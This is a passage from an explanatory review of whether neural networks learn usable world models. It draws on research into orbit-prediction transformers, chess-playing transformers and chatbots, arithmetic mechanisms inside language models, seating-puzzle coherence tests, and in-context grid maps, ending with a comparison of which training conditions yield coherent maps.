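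The recipe also depends on a simplification in their data, where one planet orbits a fixed sun that always has the same mass. Two positions are then enough to determine the next one. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varies tenfold. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly the star pulls on it, so a network with only two steps of context could not make accurate forecasts, let alone infer the force.

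### The wrong world model, or none

Liu argues in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that "world models are not unique". People can predict where a ball will land by continuing its curve, without calculating any forces. Likewise, if a transformer is trained only on planetary motion, nothing in that training favors Newton's laws over Kepler's ellipses. Liu expects that more varied tasks would change this. For example, Newton's laws still apply to chaotic motion, which ellipses can't describe.

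"The wrong world model" is a fair description of the network with 100 past positions, though "wrong" is a little harsh. If the sun's mass is fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and those three together determine its position and velocity. Kepler's description therefore distinguishes the same states as Newton's. The two descriptions differ in how easily one can use them to answer a new question, such as how strong the force is or where the planet would go after a collision.

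The description fits the original transformer much less well. Liu admits to having "swept tokenization details under the rug" in the post. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in new networks with continuous coordinates, but found a jumbled map in the original. A Keplerian model also would not explain the original transformer's failures. Kepler's ellipse has the sun at a focus, and the force always points at the sun, so a network with a usable Keplerian model should learn at least the direction of the force from a few examples.

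The evidence for the new networks is also limited to linear probes, with no interventions to show that the networks use the ellipse or the force in their forecasts. The reported results include no inductive bias probe on these networks, so it is unknown whether the two-position network would learn to predict forces any better than the original did. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian model lets a system cope with situations far outside its training data. One could test this by giving the planet a sudden push, the equivalent of a taxi detour. A network that continues an ellipse fitted to 100 past positions should make wrong forecasts for some time, while one that works from the last two positions should adjust almost at once.

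A later study that kept the 7,000 bins also supports the separation between forecasts and forces. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained nine versions of the orbit transformer, then fine-tuned each briefly on 25 force vectors per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by their cosine with the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain version averaged 0.337. The best version reached 0.544, using positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how its internal activity changes over time. These scores come from one training run per version. The most accurate version in the standard forecasting test was a different one, which received information about how the bodies move relative to each other.

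## Chess: rules that carry over to strange positions and strategy that carries over less

The orbit transformers predicted a planet's path well but could not recover the force behind it. Chess has a similar gap between following the rules and playing well. Researchers can measure both in any position, however strange, because a simple program can check whether a move is legal and a strong chess engine can evaluate whether it is good.

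### Boards read from lists of moves

Early chess studies, like those on Othello, trained transformers on lists of moves. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used 200,000 games written as pairs of squares, so "f1, b5" means the piece on f1 moves to b5. This notation let them test the model without a probe. They gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of a new game, added a starting square such as f1, and checked which square it predicted next. The notation doesn't include the type of piece, so to predict a legal move the model has to infer what is on f1, such as a bishop, and which squares it can reach.

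The model's answer was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could move. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, since real games contain sensible moves and these other pieces often had no sensible move to make. With only 15,000 training games, the rates were 74.0% and 65.5%.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in 16 million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess site. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. That setting has an Elo rating of about 1300. (Elo ratings measure strength within a pool of players, and a player with a 200-point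 lead should score about 76%.)

Linear probes, using the "mine" and "yours" labels that had worked for Othello, identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the model's internal board to delete a piece the model was about to move, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The championship version of OthelloGPT, trained on far fewer human games, had given poor results in such tests. Karvonen's results show that a model can learn a usable board representation from human games if there are enough of them.

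The model also estimated how strong the players were, which helps to predict their moves. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy (69.3% for an untrained network). The model's win rate against Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Adding a "high skill" vector to its internal activity raised the rate to 43.2% in these games but made little difference in normal ones.

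One explanation is that the model treated the random opening as evidence of weak players and so predicted weak moves. A sequence predictor can thus play badly in a strange position partly because it imitates the kind of players likely to reach it. But the edit recovered only about half of the loss.

### A transformer that sees the board

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested positions much further from the training data. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's moves in 525 million positions from Lichess games. The input is a one-line description of the current position, which gives the location of every piece and whose turn it is. The output is a probability for each of 1,968 conceivable moves. Typically only about 30 of these are legal, so a random choice would be legal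 less than 2% of the time.

This is an easier task than the one Karvonen's model faced. A model that sees only moves has to reconstruct the board, and one mistake can affect everything that follows. The model that Mészáros and colleagues trained is given the correct board at every turn. Its results therefore concern the step from state to move and don't test whether it can track the state, which is where the random-walk taxi model failed. The model also sees nothing beyond the current position. It has no record of earlier positions, so it often drifts into the draw that a player can claim when the same position occurs for the third time.

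Before training, the researchers removed the 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise when a player exchanges a pawn that has reached the far side of the board for another piece. The remaining training data therefore contained no positions in which a player had two queens. The researchers also tested the model on shuffled starting positions, including those of Chess960, a variant that rearranges the pieces behind the pawns. In the most extreme positions, White had up to 15 knights and four rooks.

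| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Other familiar positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
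| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model made four illegal moves in the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles. Each time, it moved a pinned piece, which has to stay put because it shields its own king. This mistake was rare even though 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece.

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the rules in a form it can recombine, and that mere statistical pattern matching would not do so well. The results rule out matching whole positions against memorised ones. They are weaker evidence against a heuristic bundle, because most rules of chess are local. A rule such as "a queen on d1 can go to d4 if d2 and d3 are empty" applies to a third queen just as it does to the first. Pins are a better test of whether the model learned a general procedure, because they depend on several pieces at once, and the model handled nearly all of them.

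### Strategy on strange boards

Strategy is harder to score because a position may have several good moves and Stockfish picks only one. Puzzles mostly avoid this problem because they are chosen to have a single good move. In puzzles, the model matched Stockfish almost as often on unfamiliar boards as on familiar ones, and it found the entire solution 54.7% of the time on unfamiliar boards, compared with 58.8% on familiar ones. Extra pieces evidently did little harm when there was a tactic to find.

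The lower figures for other positions are ambiguous. A player with three queens may have a dozen winning moves, so disagreeing with Stockfish need not be a mistake. For the shuffled starting positions, the researchers also report that the model's move was among Stockfish's ten best 85% to 89% of the time. But there are at most 20 legal first moves, and both players mostly choose from about 12 of them. A random choice from 12 moves would be among the ten best 83% of the time.

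The model's first move was to advance the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 72% of the Chess960 starting positions. Stockfish's two most common first moves accounted for only 31% of positions, because the best opening depends on where the pieces stand. The model seems to have carried over opening moves from standard chess that suit Chess960 less well.

### Engines and Lichess players

Mészáros and colleagues measured the model's strategy over whole games by entering it in tournaments with five weakened versions of Stockfish. It played 500 games each of standard chess, Chess960 and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece, while White still wins by checkmate. The Horde opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports such variants. The researchers also let the model play on Lichess.

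| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Tournament score (a draw counts half) | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players below it | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Human share of Lichess games | 14% | 57% | 76% |
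| Draws on Lichess | 41% | 14% | 32% |

In the tournaments, the rules carried over much better than the strategy. Between standard chess and Chess960, the share of legal moves fell by about half a percentage point, while the score fell by 25 points. In Horde, the model still made mostly legal moves but lost 85% of its games, winning 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its game counts show that this is the total.) The wins as Black are notable because the model was never trained on games where the opponent had no king. However, capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, so a learned tendency to capture could explain these wins as well as an understanding of the new goal could. Attacks on Go programs have shown that much stronger programs also have gaps in their strategy.

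On Lichess, by contrast, the model's rating was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the opponents account for the difference. Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both games, whereas people rely on patterns and memorised openings, which help them less in Chess960. The model's rating against people can therefore stay the same even if it plays worse in Chess960, because they play worse too.

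That may be part of the explanation, but the Lichess games are a poor test of it. The researchers could not choose the opponents, and 86% of the model's standard games in the table were against bots, so few were against humans who might rely on memorisation. The Chess960 opponents were also much stronger on average. Ratings are supposed to correct for this, but each variant has its own pool of players, and a 1571 rating in Chess960 ranks above a smaller share of players than a 1550 rating does in standard chess. Stockfish can also anticipate repetitions, and only 5% of the model's standard tournament games were drawn, compared with 41% on Lichess. The Lichess draws may have kept its standard rating down and hidden some of the drop.

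The tournament is the fairer comparison of standard chess and Chess960 because the model faced the same opponents in both. Full-strength Stockfish also played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the model's lower score reflects weaker play later in games that began from an unusual arrangement, rather than its opening habits.

### Marcus's argument from illegal moves

Chatbots make illegal chess moves even though their training data includes the rules and the records of a great many games. A person who knew the rules and kept track of the board would hardly ever make one. In *Generative AI's crippling failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, infers from these errors that chatbots have no robust model of the board, and he regards chess as one instance of a general failure.

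In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o gave illegal moves on 12.7% of 1,000 puzzles and Claude 3 Opus on 46.4%. A strong amateur reported in *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* that OpenAI's o4-mini played "monstrously well" for 15 moves and then hallucinated, while Grok 3 lasted only four moves. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models and found that only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when the models could ask for a list of legal moves.

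*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, objects that the argument holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. It describes human world models as "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to a tidy model only when they work well. This makes an occasional absurd error weaker evidence that a machine has no world model, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot would break rules that a child can follow.

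### Chatbots in 2026

General chatbots have since become much better at chess. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from February 2026 play each other, with 40 games per pair. At each turn, a model received the position and the earlier moves, but no list of legal moves. If its move was illegal or unreadable, it could try again up to three times.

Google's Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game. If a player makes about 40 moves in a game, that is at most one bad move in 200. GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one retry per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always averaged more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half, when the models could still rely on familiar openings. A common error was leaving their own king in check.

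*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) gives the latest ratings. On the Lichess scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna 1822, while the median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730. In ordinary positions from human games, Gemini avoided a serious mistake 89.0% of the time and Sol 86.8%. The ratings are rough because each model played only 32 games. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) also points out that all the opponents were engines and that the paper gives no margins of error.

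*ChessBench* (2026), a July analysis of a public leaderboard, gives less favourable results. The chatbot Claude wrote the analysis, and a York University site published it. The analysis rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at only 1149, which shows how much ratings differ between tests. It also reports a "coherence" score, the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the best score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764, so at most 23.6% of its games did.

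### Models trained on chess

Specialised chess models are not always better than chatbots, and they have different weaknesses. Bhaskar and colleagues found that C1-4B, a small language model fine-tuned on chess puzzles, avoided a mistake on the first move of 43.2% of puzzles but lost all 32 of its full games.

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) argues that such models mostly match patterns. Tang trained a transformer with only 25 million parameters on positions and their best moves, and it beat C1-4B on puzzles. On new checkmate puzzles, 98.5% of its answers were legal when the training positions came from puzzles, but only 28.3% were when they came from games between versions of Stockfish. Tang takes this as evidence that legality depends on the kind of positions in the training data. But the puzzle set was also about 240 times as large, so the amount of data could also explain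 the difference.

The strongest system in the October study, Queen, has a rating of 2697, but its strength is not evidence that a language model can learn chess from text. Bhaskar and colleagues built it by connecting a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela, which already plays at a near-superhuman level. When, early in training, they replaced the engine network with a written description of the board, the rating fell from 1782 to 514, the figure they assign to a model that loses every game.

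### What an illegal move proves

Marcus's argument still holds as a warning that reading the rules and many games does not guarantee reliable play, but the evidence behind it has changed. The best chatbots now rarely make illegal moves when they are given the position, though weaker ones still make many.

Illegal moves were always weak evidence that a system lacks a model of the board. Karvonen's transformer makes an illegal move about once in 500. At that rate, roughly 8% of 40-move games would contain one, which is close to the limit for the best chatbot in the ChessBench analysis. Marcus's reasoning implies that the transformer has no robust model of the board, but probes can read the board from its activity, and editing that board changes its moves. An illegal move can result from an error about one piece's position, or from a failure to account for a pin on a board that is otherwise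 correct.

The ChessBench text offers a further experiment as confirmation. When Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%. The text concedes that this could reflect trouble with working out legal moves and not with representing the board. In the remaining 27% of cases, the model had the list and still picked something else, so it failed at a task that doesn't require representing the board, such as following instructions or writing the move in the right format.

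Legal play by a chatbot does not prove that it represents the board internally. The strongest results come from models that write out long reasoning before they move, and they can keep track of the board in that text. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 96% of puzzles that required checkmate in one move, while GPT-5 Chat, which answers without such reasoning, solved 44%. Researchers would have to probe and edit a chatbot's internal activity, as Karvonen did with a far smaller model, to find out whether it also represents the board internally.

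## Large language models: sums, seating puzzles and places

The taxi, Othello and orbit models each trained on millions of examples from a single domain. A general language model trains on text about almost everything, so its knowledge of any one domain could have more gaps. People also expect it to pick up a new domain from a prompt, so it should be more flexible. Researchers have tested general models with arithmetic, seating puzzles and invented maps.

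### One subtraction, many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama3. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and did not train the models further on arithmetic. Each model treats whole numbers up to some limit, about 1,000 for Llama3, as single tokens. The prompt therefore has four tokens and the answer has one, so the models cannot write the answer digit by digit and carry, as children learn to do.

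To find the important parts of the network, the researchers ran the model on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", saved the output of one component, and inserted it while the model processed "226 − 68 =". If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer there. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high performance.

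The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found that many neurons followed a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to numbers or results with a certain remainder or digit, or to pairs of identical numbers.

A simplified version of 226 − 68 shows how such rules can add up to the right answer. Suppose three neurons are active and each adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern. One pattern, the range of 150 to 180, comes from the real neuron, and the other two are invented examples of types the researchers found.

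| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 gets three points, although no single neuron calculates it. The rough sizes of the two numbers place their difference in a range, and their last digits determine the last digit of the difference.

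Without the rule for answers ending in 8, 158 would tie with nine other numbers. The real model has many more rules, so losing one type does less damage. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell most on prompts that fitted the rule. Switching off neurons for several rules that fitted a prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't.

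The rules describe the neurons only loosely. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type, but a match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts that fitted the rule. In a small sample, they also found that the prompts Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, but these neurons supported the correct answer slightly less, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules.

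Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", rather than by memorising them or running an algorithm. Using published snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from throughout its training, the researchers found that the heuristics built up gradually, and saw no sign of the sudden change that grokking would produce.

### Numbers on a clock

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something much closer to an algorithm in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in the newer Llama3.1-8B. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

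In their account, the models represent a number with something like a ruler and four clock faces. The ruler gives the number's size. The hands of the four clocks go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. More exactly, the activity for a number *a* is roughly a weighted combination of nine values:

*a*, together with cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

If there were only one clock, a plot of these values would trace a corkscrew, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model only has to add their angles on each clock. For 47 + 38, this works as follows.

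| Clock | Angle for 47 | Angle for 38 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | its last two digits are 85 |

Neighbouring numbers on the 100 clock are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 85 into 86. The 10 clock makes them easier to distinguish because it places them 36 degrees apart. The ruler separates 85 from 185, which have the same position on every clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use the clocks because the ruler alone is too noisy for exact sums.

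To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers replaced the activity for the first number in a sum with the fitted helix for a different number. At the best layer in GPT-J, this raised the score of the new answer by 7.21 on average. Inserting the model's real activity for that number raised it by 8.34, so the helix's nine values carry most of the relevant information. A general statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

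They also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. How the MLPs build the new helix is unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the network uses identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

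but they could not find this calculation in the model.

### Rules that share a formula

The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 follows a rule in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, but its response also depends on the sum's position on the clock with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these fits, the neurons retained about 75% of their performance.

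A short formula thus generates many of the rules for addition. This was the test proposed for OthelloGPT's rules, and the addition rules pass it better than the A4 rule did, which is evidence that the arithmetic rules are related. But the step that does the adding is unexplained, and a bundle of local rules could still carry it out.

The case for a compact method is weaker outside addition, and the models evidently have no single procedure for arithmetic. The helix also worked well when GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number, but it scored lower than the statistical summary for multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 versus 6.65) and integer division by 5 (4.55 versus 5.24). Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it.

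Large language models also add unreliably. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%, and all three did worse with larger numbers. An exact algorithm would make no mistakes, but a sound method can still fail if its inputs are noisy. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the random-walk taxi model's illegal moves to a similar cause. They found that the model contained an accurate map but did not track its position reliably.

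Neither study provides much evidence about unfamiliar sums, because both used problems whose answers fit into one token, and small numbers are common in ordinary text. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split numbers into single digits and need additional steps to combine the digits.

### Three people and three seats

Arithmetic has one right answer per prompt, so it does not test whether a model treats the same state alike when reached by different routes. Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2024 by applying their compression and distinction tests to language models, using puzzles in which three people sit in three seats.

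Each puzzle is a list of statements about who sits where, and the state is the set of arrangements that the statements allow. With three people and three seats, there are six arrangements at the start. "A is in seat 2" leaves two of them, B-A-C and C-A-B. "B is two seats away from C" leaves the same two, because A must then be in the middle. A coherent model should accept the same further statements after either one. For example, "B is in seat 1" is still possible, but "B is in seat 3 and C is in seat 2" is not.

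For the compression test, the researchers wrote two lists of statements that led to the same state and asked the model about five possible further statements. The pair failed if the model judged any of the five differently after one list than after the other. The distinction test measured how often a model recognised that a statement was possible in one state but not in another. The models could write out their reasoning before each answer.

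| Model | Fully specified puzzles | Compression | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, yet it contradicted itself on 79% of the pairs in the compression test. (The paper's text says that no model scored above 40% on compression, but its table gives 0.53 for the larger Qwen model.)

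The test is as strict here as it was for the taxi routes. If contradictions were independent, a model that judged 27% of the individual statements inconsistently would score 0.21, the same as GPT-4. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would score 0.03. A model can also do well on compression by giving the same answer to everything, which may be why GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on compression but did much worse on distinction.

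The two kinds of puzzle also require different skills. In a fully specified puzzle, the model has to find the one arrangement that fits. In the compression test, several arrangements often fit, and the model has to work out what is still possible by considering all of them or searching for one that works. GPT-4 may have represented definite facts well but reasoned badly about possibilities. That would still be a failure of coherence as Vafa and colleagues define it, but a narrower one than lacking any model of who sits where.

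The results also predate models trained to reason at length. Such a model could list all six arrangements and cross out those that a statement excludes. The 2024 scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that GPT-4 was inconsistent even when allowed to reason in writing.

### Maps made of unrelated words

A language model can learn about real places from its training text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed models for this knowledge in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Building a map of a place that exists only in the prompt is harder, because the model has no remembered facts about it to use.

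Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with maps made of common words. They assigned a random word to each square of a four-by-four or five-by-five grid. The prompt was a long list of the words visited on a random walk across the grid, so each word was next to the previous one on the hidden grid. Other prompts listed pairs of neighbouring words from a line of 16 or 25.

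They first tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and a version of OLMo 2, all open models. To see whether a model had formed a map, they averaged its recent activity for each word and compared distances between these averages with distances on the grid, counted in blocks. As the walk went on, the two sets of distances generally came to match, although in some cases the match later got worse. Park and colleagues had reported the same effect in 2025.

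The models had trouble using this map. When they continued the walk directly, they reliably chose a neighbor of the last word. Their performance dropped sharply when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although only a short stretch of other tokens separated the two. The internal maps were about equally good in both conditions. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a probe can read it but the model does not use it for the task.

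The researchers did not edit the maps to see what would change, so the maps may have had no effect on the models' predictions, even when the models did well. A model can also continue a walk without a map, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. A walk of 1,500 words on the larger grid makes each possible move about 19 times, which provides many examples to copy. The map might even be a by-product. If a network blends each word with the words around it, words that are neighbours on the grid will end up with similar activity whether or not anything later uses the similarity.

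### Two squares down

A second task makes copying less useful. After the walk, the prompt gives about ten pairs of words that follow a hidden rule, for example that the second word is two squares below the first. The model must then apply the rule to a new word. The task resembles the inductive bias probe, except that the examples are in the prompt, which Vafa and colleagues explicitly allow in their definition.

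The open models did poorly. Their best scores, about 40%, came on the four-by-four grid with one-step and two-step rules. Even these scores are weak evidence of a usable map. For the one-step rule, guessing among the words that had appeared next to the given one would be right 33% of the time.

A shortcut would do even better on the two-step rule. Two words two squares apart in a straight line share one neighbour, while diagonal neighbours share two. Each word on the four-by-four grid has exactly two others two squares away in a straight line, one in its row and one in its column, so a model that only counted shared neighbours and then guessed between those two would be right half the time.

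When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right on the smaller grid, so working out the rule was not the main difficulty. Longer walks did not help, and neither did showing the models completed examples of the whole task. Activity for the words in the example pairs also reflected the grid less well than activity for the same words in the walk, so the models' representation of the grid may have weakened by the time they had to use it.

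Lepori and colleagues then tested four of the leading reasoning models of 2025, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some were reasonably accurate on lines but far less accurate on grids. Yet all but Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the next word of a walk well, especially on grids, so good next-step predictions were weak evidence of an accurate map, as with the taxi models.

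A person could solve the grid task on paper by placing the four words with only two neighbours at the corners, filling in the rest from there, and using the example pairs to work out which way is down. A line is easier because each word leads to the next. The Gemini models reached near-perfect accuracy when given the coordinates, so they could apply the rule once they knew the layout. When the researchers asked only for a description of the structure behind a walk, the models often, but not always, recognised a grid of the right size. The grading was lenient, since a description could pass without placing any word correctly. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their answers to the main task but did not make them perfect.

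### Keeping track on the page

Written reasoning could help with a limitation seen in OthelloGPT, which has too few layers to update the board after every move. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can do one update, write down the result and start the next update from there. The number of updates then depends on the length of the text instead of the number of layers.

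Writing down intermediate states can also turn an unfamiliar history into a familiar situation. On the four-junction square, the rule predictor failed after north, south and east because it counted turns without recording where they led. If a model writes the junction after each turn (northwest, southwest, southeast), it then only has to choose a direction from the southeast corner, which the training trips cover. Provided the model relies on the junction it wrote down, the unusual history no longer matters, and the model can work out in text a state that it does not reliably represent internally.

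Some evidence supports this. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) converts visual scenes into text with coordinates and asks language models about them. The models answer local questions well but have trouble keeping the whole scene consistent, and reasoning explicitly about space improves their results significantly. *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (2026) tests how well models that also process images navigate a city. Prompting them to state the key landmarks and the direction of the destination substantially increases their success. This suggests that they had relevant knowledge they did not use until they put it into words. The large advantage of reasoning models in chess puzzles also suggests this.

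Comparisons between models are hard to interpret, however, because a reasoning model usually also differs from a plain one in size and training. A cleaner test is to limit the reasoning of a single model. When Lepori and colleagues cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens, the lowest setting available, it often did worse at both predicting the next word and applying the hidden rule. But when they turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning completely, it did better in many cases, sometimes dramatically. It improved most often when predicting the next word on a line.

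Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash's written reasoning was sometimes faulty, and that without it the model had to rely on a better internal representation. Copying can also solve the task of predicting a neighbour on a line, so the reasoning could add little and might introduce errors. If this is right, written reasoning helps when a task needs more steps than the network can do internally, and can hurt otherwise.

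Writing down a state also helps only if the model can work out what the state is. The reasoning models failed most of the time to reconstruct a grid of 16 or 25 words, even with thousands of tokens to do it in. Early trials suggested that the token limit on the Gemini models made little difference. Gemini and GPT models have improved since, so the result may not hold for newer versions.

Small errors can also accumulate in a chain of written steps. If a model updates a position correctly 98% of the time and never checks its work, it will complete 30 updates without a mistake only about 55% of the time. *UrbanGeoEval* (2026), which gave 18 language models raw geometric data about cities, found that failures on complex questions often came from brittle basic spatial skills, and less often from the logic that connected the steps.

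## Which conditions produce coherent maps

Nearly all of these models predict well on familiar material, but only some have a map they can use on unfamiliar material. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Training data | What the model represents | Does it use this? | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 20 million games of random legal moves | Almost the whole board | Yes | Little, mainly missed turns and late positions |
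| Othello, championship games | 140,000 expert games | The board, poorly | Little evidence | A forced move, or an unusual order of moves |
| Taxi, random walks | 91 million wandering routes | Intersections, legal moves and most streets | Yes | Being far from the destination late in a ride |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 2.9 million direct routes, or 31 million with simulated traffic | Direction to the destination, and position less well | Direction yes, position weakly | A single forced turn |
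| Orbits, coordinate bins | 10 million simulated solar systems | A jumbled map of space | Untested | Learning forces from a few examples |
| Orbits, continuous coordinates | Simulated ellipses around a fixed sun | Ellipses with 100 past positions, forces with two | Untested | Untested |
| Chess from lists of moves | 16 million human games | The board and the players' skill | Yes | Random openings, which weaken its play |
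| Chess from positions | 525 million positions with an engine's moves | Untested (the input gives the board) | Untested | Strategy in unfamiliar variants |
| Sums in language models | General text | Numbers, as a ruler and clocks | Yes | Larger numbers |
| Word grids in language models | General text, with a walk in the prompt | Distances on the grid | Often not | A question about the grid instead of the next step |

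The Othello and taxi cases allow the closest comparisons because they include networks of the same design trained on different data. In both cases, networks trained on aimless sequences formed better maps than those trained on purposeful ones.

### Wandering routes and expert routes

The taxi models' prompts contain an origin and a destination, which together nearly determine the shortest route. A model can therefore predict most turns on such a route from these two points and a sense of direction, without tracking the taxi's position. This matches what the shortest-path models learned: they captured direction well and position poorly. On a random walk, the destination helps much less, because the model has to predict which turns are legal, and that depends on where the taxi is.

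Wandering also makes a map more compact than separate rules. On the four-junction square, a taxi that starts at the southwest corner can make ten turns in 1,024 ways, since every junction has two exits. All 1,024 routes end at either the southwest or the northeast corner. A model that keeps track of the junction can treat them as two cases, while a model with a rule for each route needs 1,024 rules. A map gives no comparable reduction for the two shortest trips.

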